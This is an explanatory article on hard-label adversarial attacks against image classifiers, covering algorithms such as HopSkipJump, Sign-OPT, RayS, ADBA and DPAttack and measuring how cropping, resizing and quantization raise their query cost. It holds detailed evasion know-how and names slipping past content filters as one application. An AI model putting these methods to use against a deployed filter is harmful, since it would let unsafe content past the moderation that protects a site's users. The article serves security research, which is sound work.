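# Decision-based attacks on image classifiers behind preprocessing

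## What the attacker sees and what the system does to an image

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tiger cat" or "unsafe". A decision-based attack alters a picture slightly until the classifier returns a wrong name, and the attacker sees only the names it returns. Researchers also call these hard-label attacks, where a hard label is a category name without a score or probability. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) identified these attacks as a separate category and presented what they described as the first effective one for large networks and natural photographs.

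Since then, most researchers have tested such attacks on the network alone. In a deployed system, other software first decodes the file, shrinks and crops the image, and often rounds its pixel values or compresses it, which can erase some of the attacker's changes. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) included these steps in the system they attacked in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*.

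### One photograph through the pipeline

For example, a system might receive a colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, saved as a JPEG, and classify it with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for neural networks, supplies a trained copy, and its *resnet18* page lists the preprocessing steps.

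Decoding comes first. A JPEG file stores the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the picture, and a decoder turns these back into red, green and blue values. The calculation has one answer in theory, but the libraries OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce slightly different values from the same file, partly because some of them use a faster version of the calculation, according to *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software. The decoder outputs a grid with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, 3,145,728 numbers in all.

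The next step resizes the grid to 256 by 256, which leaves one new pixel for every sixteen old ones. The interpolation method determines each new pixel's value. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single old pixel; bilinear interpolation, the setting for ResNet-18, takes a weighted average of four; bicubic interpolation uses sixteen. Few phone photographs are square. Given a single number, PyTorch's *Resize* function scales the shorter edge to that length and keeps the proportions, so a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph becomes about 341 by 256.

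A centre crop then keeps only the middle 224 by 224 pixels, so the margins never reach the network. This removes 23% of the resized pixels from the square photograph and about 43% from the 4,000 by 3,000 one.

This leaves 150,528 numbers. The software divides each by 255 to bring it between 0 and 1, then normalizes it by subtracting a fixed mean for that colour and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. A red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after the first step and 0.074 after the second. The network computes a score for each of its 1,000 categories, and the system returns the name of the highest-scoring category.

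Other systems prepare images differently. According to PyTorch's guide to its pretrained models, there is no standard method: it depends on how the developers trained the model and can change even between two versions of the same network's weights. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) covers three common decoders and six common resizing methods. *SysNoise* has four decoders and eleven resizing methods, which make 44 combinations before counting image sizes. An outsider who submits a photograph sees none of these choices. Even without an attacker, mismatches between the training system and the deployed one, in preprocessing and elsewhere, lowered the accuracy of the classifiers in *SysNoise* by up to 9.97%.

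### Notation

Sitawarin and colleagues write f for the classifier and t for a preprocessor, meaning any step that changes the image before the classifier receives it. The system turns a submitted image x into t(x) and returns the label f(t(x)). When there are several steps, t stands for the whole chain, so here t(x) = crop(resize(x)). The preprocessors and the classifier together make up the pipeline.

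The original space is the set of images a user can submit, and the model space is the set of images the classifier receives. In the running example, a point in the original space has 3,145,728 coordinates and a point in the model space has 150,528, about one twenty-first as many. Many originals must therefore map to the same model-space image. For example, two photographs that differ only in the trimmed margin have the same t(x), so they get the same label. Normalization is invertible, so it loses no information. It is simplest to treat it as part of f, which leaves model-space values between 0 and 1.

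Quantization, which rounds pixel values to a fixed set of levels, is also part of t. An ordinary 8-bit image file has 256 levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Quantization doesn't change the image's size. Attack algorithms usually calculate with values between these levels, so small changes can be lost. If an algorithm moves a pixel value from 0.502 to 0.503, the change disappears when the attacker saves the file, because both values round to 128/255.

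Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish an attacker who can alter the output of the preprocessing t from one who can alter only its input. Research had traditionally assumed access to the output, but they consider access to the input more realistic. Input-only access clearly describes an ordinary user of an online service, who uploads x and cannot submit t(x) directly.

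### Adversarial examples and four kinds of access

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. It can be written as x′ = x + δ, where δ is a small change and f(t(x′)) differs from the correct label f(t(x)). In an example from Brendel and colleagues, a network that recognizes a tiger cat labels the picture "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values, though a person still sees a cat. The problem is older than modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates the effective method against neural networks to 2013.

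How an attacker finds δ depends on what the system gives away.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model, which researchers call white-box access, can compute the gradient. For each of the 150,528 input values, the gradient gives the direction and strength of the change in the network's output if that value increases slightly. One calculation gives these values for the whole image. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, and NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study it.

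Some systems return a score with the label, such as "tiger cat, 91.0%". If the attacker brightens a patch of the image and resubmits it, the score might fall to 90.6%. The attacker can estimate the gradient numerically from many such changes, without seeing inside the network.

With hard labels only, both replies are "tiger cat", so the attacker cannot tell whether brightening the patch helped unless the image is already close to the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the returned label changes. A hard-label attack therefore has to search only a narrow region around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

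A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target while the attacker builds the image. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and submits them in the hope that the target makes the same mistakes. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for examples made against several substitutes at once. But to train a good substitute, the attacker needs to know something about the target's training data or get many labels from the target.

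Content filters are a natural case for hard labels. Sitawarin and colleagues name the detection of abusive, harmful or otherwise unsafe content as a use in which evasion matters. Someone who uploads a picture to a filtered site gets a hard label by seeing whether the picture appears, without needing a technical interface. Brendel and colleagues argued more broadly that real applications rarely expose scores. This seems too strong as a general rule, since NIST describes cloud services that return either labels or confidences. But an attacker who receives scores can ignore them, so a hard-label attack works against both kinds of service, and hiding the scores mostly slows the attack.

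### Targets, budgets and distances

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder when there are many categories. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, pushed images in directions taken from random pictures outside the target category and counted how often the label became the target at any point along the way. The label became the target for 21% of directions on a dataset with ten categories, 3.6% on one with a hundred, and 0.5% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. When they took the direction from a picture of the target category, the ImageNet figure rose to 10%. The two kinds of attack are the same against a filter with two labels, because an image can stop being "unsafe" only by becoming "safe".

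In a query, the attacker submits one image to the system and receives a label. The query budget is the number of queries allowed for attacking one image. Yuan and colleagues test budgets from 500 to 5,000. Sitawarin and colleagues allow 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 test images unless they state otherwise, so one full run of one attack can take five million queries. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for an evasion, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what size of change counts as success. Even 5,000 queries can give the attacker little information, because a yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit. Against a two-label filter, the attacker therefore gets at most 5,000 bits with which to adjust 150,528 values.

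Attacks are usually scored in one of two ways. Yuan and colleagues fix a maximum size of change and count how many attacks stay within it. Sitawarin and colleagues let each attack use its full query budget and then measure how large a change it still needs. For each image, they take the Euclidean (ℓ2) size of the change in the original space, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. They call the average over the test images the adversarial distance, and a smaller distance means a stronger attack.

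Suppose an attack changes each of the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01. The distance is

√(150,528 × 0.01²) = 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9.

A change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which most people would have trouble noticing. So 3.9 is a small distance, and it is close to what good attacks achieve. In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues against ResNet-18 with no preprocessing, the strongest untargeted attack ended at an average distance of 3.6. The strongest targeted attack ended at 19.1, which would be about 0.05 per value if the change were even across the picture.

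The change is rarely spread evenly, and the ℓ2 distance does not show how it is distributed. Turning five black pixels white changes fifteen values by 1 each, which again gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 (√15), but the result is five white dots on an otherwise untouched picture. Yuan and colleagues instead use ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.01 for the faint overall change and 1 for the five dots, so results in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ cannot be converted into each other.

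The distance also grows with image size. The same change of 0.01 per value, applied to the whole photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, gives a distance of 17.7, although it is no easier to see. Sitawarin and colleagues advise against comparing average distances between some of their experiments where the input sizes differ.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, knows and wants. The one in *Preprocessors Matter!* has four conditions:

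- The attacker may submit any image, of any dimensions, and the system crops or resizes it to the size that the classifier needs.
- The system returns one label per query.
- The number of queries for each image is limited.
- The attacker knows nothing else about the system, and that includes the preprocessing.

The attacker wants to get as many images as possible misclassified, through a targeted or untargeted attack, while changing each image as little as possible. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to f(t(x′)) ≠ f(t(x)), using at most Q queries.

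Some of these assumptions favor the attacker, since a real service may refuse odd files or react to thousands of uploads from one account. Assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the preprocessing puts them at a disadvantage they may not have in practice. PyTorch publishes the full preprocessing recipe for its models, and an attacker could reasonably start by guessing that a service uses a common recipe.

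The more common threat model gives the attacker the same label-only access but has no preprocessing step t. Yuan and colleagues define their target as a function f that acts directly on the attacker's image, and they also give the attacker at least one sample picture of the target category. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who gets only the top label, for example through an online service's programming interface (API). With or without preprocessing, the attacker sends an image x and receives a label, but with preprocessing the label belongs to t(x), which the attacker has never seen.

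## How labels alone can guide an attack

Near the decision boundary, a single label shows which side of the boundary an image is on. A decision-based attack combines many of these labels to choose a direction in which to move the image.

Most of these attacks follow the same scheme. The attacker first finds any image with a wrong label, however little it resembles the original. The attacker then runs a binary search along the straight line between the two images, querying the midpoint, keeping the half on which the label changes, and repeating. Ten queries narrow the line to about a thousandth of its length. The attacker uses the remaining queries to move along the decision boundary towards the point nearest the original.

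The attacks differ mainly in how they choose each move. They were designed for a bare classifier f, so the formulas in this section leave out the preprocessing t.

### The Boundary Attack

The method that Brendel and colleagues introduced, the Boundary Attack, is a random walk. For an untargeted attack it starts from pure noise: the attacker draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again until the label is wrong. A targeted attack starts from any picture that the classifier already puts in the target category. Each round then has four steps:

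1. Draw random noise for every pixel value and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Add the noise, then adjust the image so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. The image has now moved sideways, on a sphere centred on the original. Query it.
3. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original and query again.
4. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise return to the previous one.

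There is no separate binary search, because the small inward moves bring the image to the boundary by themselves.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the walk. At a small enough scale, a smooth boundary is nearly flat and cuts a small sphere around the current image in half, so about 50% of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably within one step, and the attacker shortens the sideways step. The attacker also shortens the inward step when it fails too often and lengthens it when it nearly always succeeds. Near the closest point, hardly any room remains to move inward, and the attack has converged when the inward step approaches zero.

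Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with the standard white-box attacks Carlini & Wagner and DeepFool on ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18. For each attack, they calculated the mean squared change per pixel value in each of 250 images, then took the median. The Boundary Attack's median was less than half of Carlini & Wagner's and a third larger than DeepFool's. So labels alone were enough to find changes about as small as those found with full knowledge of the network.

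The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions per image, averaged over 20 images, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack's total is 240 times the limit of 5,000 queries in the experiments of Sitawarin and colleagues. An attacker who stops early needs far fewer queries. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture looked clearly like a cat and showed no trace of the Dalmatian, but the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian.

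When Brendel and colleagues attacked one image ten times, the runs ended at basically two solutions, at similar distances from the original image. The walk finds a boundary point that is closer to the original than its neighbours are, but it may not be the closest point on the whole boundary.

Brendel and colleagues also tested the Boundary Attack on networks with defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradients nearly vanish. A simple gradient-based attack failed completely on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. On the digits, the median squared change rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubled, so the distance grew by about 50%. They call the sizes fairly similar, which fits the digits better than the photographs.

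### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards any sideways step that restores the correct label, which wastes information about which directions to avoid. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate the gradient at the boundary.

Let x be the original image and xₖ the current point on the boundary after k rounds. Write φ(z) = +1 if the image z has a wrong label (in a targeted attack, the target label), and φ(z) = −1 otherwise. The attacker draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each of length 1, moves a small distance r from xₖ in each direction, and queries the results. The estimate is the average

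v = (1/n) · Σᵢ φ(xₖ + r·uᵢ) · uᵢ.

Each probe contributes its own direction to v if it keeps the wrong label, and the opposite direction if it brings back the correct one. If the boundary is nearly flat at this scale, every term points at least partly towards the wrong-label side. The terms' components along the boundary are random and tend to cancel, so v is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, which is also the direction of the gradient there.

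The attacker then takes a step of size s in this direction and searches back towards the original:

xₖ₊₁ = α·x + (1 − α)·(xₖ + s·v/‖v‖₂).

The step leads deeper into the wrong-label region. A binary search then finds the α between 0 and 1 that puts the next point back on the boundary. At the closest boundary point, the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, and each round brings the line a little closer to that angle. For attacks measured in ℓ∞, Chen and colleagues keep only the sign of each component of v and clip the pixel values instead of moving along a straight line.

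They prove two results about the method. First, as r approaches zero, the direction of the average v approaches that of the true gradient. Their bound on the error grows with (r·d)², where d is the number of values in the image, so r has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. Second, if the attacker knew the true gradient and shortened the steps at a suitable rate, the line to the original would approach a right angle with the boundary. This supports the design but doesn't quite cover the attack as people run it, because the proof is for two categories and needs steps that shrink faster than the current distance divided by √k. In the default settings that *PopSkipJump* (2021) restates, the step is exactly that size.

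With those settings, the binary search stops when its interval is d^(−3/2) times the current distance. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the search takes about 26 queries. The probe length r is the distance divided by d. At a distance of 20, a probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0000003, roughly one ten-thousandth of a level in an 8-bit file, so rounding to 8 bits would erase almost every probe.

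### A case with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two values, x and y. The original is (0, 0), and the label changes when x + 2y exceeds 2. The attacker has found the point (2, 2), where x + 2y = 6, so the classifier mislabels it.

A binary search on the line from (2, 2) to the original at (0, 0) reaches the boundary at (0.667, 0.667), a distance of 0.943 from the original. The gradient of x + 2y is (1, 2), or (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length 1. A step of length 1 in this direction leads to (1.114, 1.561). Another binary search back towards the original reaches the boundary at (0.526, 0.737), a distance of 0.905. A second round of stepping and searching reduces the distance to 0.897. The smallest possible distance is 2/√5 = 0.894, at (0.4, 0.8).

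With labels only, the attacker must estimate the gradient direction, (1, 2). Suppose the four probes from (0.667, 0.667) go a tiny distance right, up, left and down. The first two keep the wrong label and the last two restore the correct one, so the four terms sum to a vector along (1, 1). This is only 18 degrees from the gradient, but it also points directly away from the original. The attacker therefore steps outward, searches back along the same line, and ends at the same point, having made no progress.

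Six probes at intervals of 60 degrees do better, giving a direction 3 degrees off the gradient and a new distance of 0.910. The accuracy of the estimate therefore matters a great deal, even when the attacker already has roughly the right direction.

### Searching over directions

Instead of moving a point along the boundary, the attacker can stand at the original and look for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. For a direction θ, define

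g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖₂ has a wrong label.

The attack is then a search, called ray search, for the θ with the smallest g(θ). In the two-pixel case, g is 0.943 for the direction (1, 1) and 0.894 for (1, 2). The label changes abruptly, but g changes gradually with θ, at least where the boundary is smooth, so ordinary optimization methods can be used. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, see this as the main advantage over boundary walks, which they say lack convergence guarantees. That criticism is too strong for HopSkipJump, because Chen and colleagues proved that it converges, although their proof assumes access to the true gradient.

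OPT, a ray-search attack from 2019, estimates the gradient of g by tilting θ slightly in a random direction u, measuring how much g changes, and weighting u by that change. Each value of g requires its own binary search, so a single random direction can take a dozen queries or more.

Sign-OPT (2020) reduces this to one query by testing only whether g rises or falls. The attacker tilts the direction and checks the label at the old distance g(θ). A correct label means the boundary is further away in the new direction, and a wrong one means it is at least as close. With two pixels, tilting (1, 1) to (1, 1.1) at the distance 0.943 leads to (0.634, 0.698). There x + 2y is 2.03, so the label is wrong and the tilt has brought the boundary closer. The attacker adds up many random directions, typically 200 per estimate, with the signs from these tests and moves θ accordingly. This uses far fewer queries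 than OPT but loses information, since a large improvement and a tiny one count the same.

### Why dimension drives the query cost

Six probes were enough for two pixels, but a real image has so many dimensions that almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.0026 with the gradient.

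Ma and colleagues derived how much averaging helps. For a version of Sign-OPT that makes its n random directions perpendicular to each other, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is very nearly

√(2n / (π·d)).

With the usual 200 queries and d = 150,528, this gives a cosine of 0.029, or an angle of more than 88 degrees. For CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072, 200 queries give a cosine of 0.20. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries, and reaching 0.5 on the larger image would take about 59,000 queries for a single estimate. HopSkipJump also averages signed random directions, so similar arithmetic should apply to it.

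An estimate with a cosine of 0.029 still points slightly in the right direction, and many small steps together make progress. But a budget of 5,000 queries allows at most 25 such estimates.

One remedy is to sample in a smaller space. QEBA, a 2020 variant of HopSkipJump, restricts the random directions to a subspace, such as one made of low-frequency patterns, which vary smoothly across the picture. The attacker can produce such patterns by drawing noise on a coarse grid and enlarging it, so that neighbouring pixels change together. This works to the extent that the gradient also varies smoothly, because the attacker cannot estimate any part of the gradient outside the subspace, however many queries they make.

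*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* includes variants that draw random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the 268,203 dimensions of a 299 by 299 colour image. If the whole gradient lay in the smaller space, 200 queries would give an expected cosine of 0.12 instead of 0.02.

### Substitute models and momentum

Another remedy is to start with a better guess at the gradient of g than random noise. Ma and colleagues get this guess, called a prior, from a substitute model like those in transfer attacks. They find where the current ray crosses the substitute's boundary, calculate how the substitute's scores at that point change with the ray's direction, and use the result as the prior.

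The prior can be used in two ways. Prior-Sign-OPT adds it to the random directions and gives it the same weight as each of them. Prior-OPT measures how quickly g changes along the prior and weights it accordingly, which takes a few extra binary searches. The weighting matters when the prior is good. If the prior's cosine with the true gradient is 0.3, ten times what 200 random queries achieve on a 224 by 224 image, then according to the paper's formula, equal weighting among 200 directions gives an estimate with an expected cosine of only 0.049. With an accurate weight, the estimate keeps a cosine of at least 0.3. A useless prior does little harm in Prior-OPT, because g hardly changes along it and its weight stays small.

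*Improving the Convergence Rate* changes how the attacker uses the gradient estimates. Its attack, ARS-OPT, applies Nesterov's acceleration, a standard optimization technique. The attacker keeps a running record of earlier moves, called the momentum, and blends it with the current direction to get a point slightly ahead. The attacker then estimates the gradient at that point and uses the estimate to update both the direction and the momentum. PARS-OPT adds priors from substitute models.

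In theory, the remaining error of an idealized version shrinks much faster than that of Sign-OPT, in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds rather than (ln T)/T. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, so that it has a single valley. Brendel and colleagues found two solutions for one image, which suggests that real boundaries don't have this shape.

The paper tests the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, which recognizes images by applying small filters across them. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance after a given number of queries. On these 299 by 299 images, changing every value by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 distance of 5.2. ARS-OPT-S is the variant that samples in 9,408 dimensions.

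| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 4,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 26.3 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 23.3 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 58.3 | 18.0 | 9.3 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 13.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 24.2 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 24.0 | 12.7 |
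| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

The smaller sampling space makes a large difference. QEBA reaches a shorter untargeted distance after 4,000 queries than HopSkipJump does after 10,000. It also beats ARS-OPT-S in the untargeted columns, although QEBA is several years older.

Momentum alone does not help untargeted attacks here, where ARS-OPT is slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. It does help in long targeted attacks, where ARS-OPT ends at a distance of 12.7 and Sign-OPT at 16.3. Combining momentum with a smaller space reduces the distance to 7.4. Momentum also helps in untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT reached an average distance of 24.0 and Sign-OPT 35.7.

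Substitutes save the most queries at the start. In untargeted attacks, Prior-OPT with two substitutes needs 4,000 queries to reach a distance that Sign-OPT doesn't reach in 10,000. In targeted attacks the advantage fades, and by 20,000 queries Prior-OPT is behind Sign-OPT. One possible reason is that a ray that reaches the target category in the attacked network may miss that category in the substitute. Ma and colleagues then have to choose another target category for the substitute, which may make it less useful for reaching the real target.

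The substitutes in this test, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, are convolutional networks with designs related to Inception-v4. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* warns that a substitute helps much less when its architecture differs from the target's, as when a convolutional network stands in for a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't count on having a substitute as similar to it as these were.

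### Searching over signs

When the change is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can work without estimating gradients. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, and successful changes often shift every value by the maximum allowed. The attacker can therefore represent a direction as a list of plus and minus signs that specify whether to raise or lower each value.

RayS, another ray-search attack from 2020, starts with a plus sign for every pixel value. The attacker reverses the signs in one half of the list, then in the other, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. The attacker then does the same with quarters, eighths, and so on. Starting with large blocks makes sense because the gradient tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels. The original method handles only untargeted ℓ∞ attacks.

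RayS measures the distance to the boundary with a binary search, which takes ten queries on average. In *ADBA* (2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues point out that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. Their attack reverses two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the current best distance. If neither gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the old direction. If only one does, the attack switches to it. If both do, the attack tries a shorter distance and keeps searching until only one direction gives a wrong label.

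The number of queries needed to compare two directions depends on the test distance. If that distance is the median of the likely boundary distances, each direction has an even chance of giving a wrong label. Assuming the two results are independent, they differ half the time, so a comparison takes on average two attempts of two queries each, or four queries. Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six networks and take this as confirmation of the calculation. Their average includes rounds that end after two queries because neither direction works, so it is weaker support than it appears.

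ADBA still used fewer queries than RayS. With changes of at most 0.05 per value and up to 10,000 queries, the median version of ADBA succeeded on 99.5% of 1,000 images against ResNet-50, using 686 queries on average. RayS succeeded on 98.8%, using 1,244 on average. Within 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on roughly 90% of the images and RayS on roughly 80%.

The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack*, which came out in January 2026 under the name DPAttack, improves on ADBA in two ways. First, it starts with a better list of signs, calculated from the picture alone. The attacker splits the picture into small blocks, breaks each block down into wave patterns as JPEG does, and measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block. The attacker then generates random noise with the same variation, turns it back into pixels, and takes the signs of the result. The resulting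 direction contains mostly coarse patterns, which networks tend to be more sensitive to.

On ResNet-50 this brought the boundary much closer from the start, to an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. The explanation is less well supported than the effect. The paper reports a strong match between the variation in clean pictures and the sensitivity of ResNet-50, but the match holds only for the two colour channels. For brightness, the channel that matters most, the paper's own correlation is only 0.03.

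DPAttack also changes which signs the attacker reverses together. RayS and ADBA cut the list of signs into equal parts, which can split a coherent patch. DPAttack treats each run of identical signs in the starting direction as one unit. For an ImageNet picture, this reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size.

The new starting direction and the new search seem to help only when combined. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's original starting direction and search succeeded on 75.5% of images. Replacing either one alone left the success rate at 75.5%, while replacing both raised it to 85.5%.

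The gain is largest at very small budgets. These are the success rates against ResNet-50 with changes of at most 0.05, for the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size during the attack:

| Queries allowed | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test used 200 images, so the lead over ADBA at 1,000 queries is only eight images. At 50 queries the lead is 65 images, far too many to be due to chance. The starting direction requires no queries, but choosing the block size takes about 15 on a standard network, and this version had no successes with a limit of five queries.

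Targeted attacks are harder to start, because most directions never reach the target category. GuidedRay, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, focuses on finding one that does. The attacker takes a sample picture of the target category and alters it at random with noise, a rotation, a crop or a change of colour. The attacker then subtracts the original picture from the altered one, value by value, and uses the signs of the differences as the direction. The attacker tests a single point in that direction, as far from the original as the altered picture is. If the classifier gives that point the target label, the search continues as in RayS. Otherwise the attacker drops the direction, even though it might have worked at another distance, and tries the next.

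A more varied set of candidate directions is more likely to include one that works. Yuan and colleagues built sets of 200 directions on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each set contained at least one that reached the target. Such a direction appeared in 73% of the sets of very similar directions and 98% of the most varied sets. On ImageNet, 55% of the varied sets contained a working direction, compared with 6% of the sets that RayS generates.

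With one sample picture of the target category and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded in 81.0% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5% for the best rival. On ImageNet it succeeded in 40.2%, while HopSkipJump came next at 35.5% and RayS never succeeded. With 30 sample pictures, GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate rose to 77.4%. But the ImageNet test allowed every value to change by up to 0.2, four times the limit in the ADBA and DPAttack results above. That is 51 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for a person to notice easily.

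## How preprocessing raises the cost of an attack

The formulas in the previous section assume that every change the attacker makes reaches the classifier. But in a deployed system, some changes to x leave t(x) unchanged. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini call this invariance in *Preprocessors Matter!* and give it as the reason decision-based attacks can work less well on a pipeline than on a bare network.

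Invariance in the preprocessing t wastes queries and adds to the adversarial distance. The attacker learns nothing new about the classifier from a second query with the same t(x). A change that t removes has no effect on the label but still counts towards the distance.

### Changes that never reach the classifier

A centre crop from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps 150,528 of the picture's 196,608 values. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to change the margin, which the crop discards. If an attack spreads its change evenly over the whole picture, 23% of the squared distance between the original and altered pictures lies in the margin. Restoring the margin's original values would shorten the distance by an eighth without changing the classifier's label.

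Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 leaves one pixel for every 21, so about 95% of the independent ways to change the photograph have no effect on the result. This is true of nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, but each discards different information. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies 5% of the pixels and ignores the rest. At this ratio, bilinear interpolation reads four pixels for each new one, or 19% of the photograph, and bicubic interpolation reads 77%. Both take weighted averages, so if the attacker brightens one pixel and darkens the next, the changes may cancel.

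Sitawarin and colleagues illustrate nearest-neighbour resizing with a classifier that receives a single pixel and changes its answer when the value passes 0.5. The attacker submits a block of four pixels, all with the value 0, and the system keeps only the top left one. Raising that pixel by 0.5 is enough to change the answer, and it puts the altered block at a distance of 0.5 from the original. An attacker who doesn't know which pixel is kept and raises all four by 0.5 produces a block at a distance of 1.

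If the system averages the four pixels instead, the smallest change that works is raising all four by 0.5, so the attacker has to accept the distance of 1. Random changes to the four pixels are less effective because increases and decreases partly cancel in the average.

Quantization hinders an attack in large part by wasting queries. HopSkipJump's default probes are so small that 8-bit rounding erases the change to almost every pixel value. The exceptions are values almost exactly halfway between two levels, which jump by a full level.

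For a probe at a distance of 20, about ten of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image would jump in this way at 8 bits. At 4 bits, with only 16 levels, the expected number is below one, so roughly half the probes would give the classifier the same image as before. The other half would test a change quite different from the one the attacker recorded. Rounding also hampers the binary search, because its last queries locate the point at which one value rounds up or down, which is little help in finding the classifier's boundary.

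JPEG compression rounds the strengths of the wave patterns instead of the pixel values. The rounding is generally coarser for fine patterns, and lower quality settings make it coarser for all patterns. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on hidden triggers in training data, describes the effect as suppressing high-frequency components, or fine detail. This hinders attacks that draw independent noise for each pixel, because such noise is spread evenly over coarse and fine patterns, and compression removes much of the fine part.

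### The measured distances

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much harder preprocessing makes an attack by putting different preprocessors in front of ResNet-18. They ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and, for targeted attacks only, QEBA, with 5,000 queries per image. They tried about five settings per attack and reported the best result.

The table shows the average distance for untargeted HopSkipJump when the attack is preprocessor-unaware, meaning it treats the whole pipeline as a bare classifier. The last two columns are calculated from the published distances. The typical change per value is the distance divided by the square root of the number of values, then multiplied by 255. Chen and colleagues use the same conversion.

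| Preprocessing | Submitted image, pixels per side | Distance | Multiple of the bare-network distance | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Centre crop to 224 | 256 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Resize to 224, nearest | 1,024 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Resize to 224, bicubic | 1,024 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Resize to 224, bilinear | 1,024 | 25.5 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
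| Quantization, 8 bits | 224 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Quantization, 6 bits | 224 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Quantization, 4 bits | 224 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
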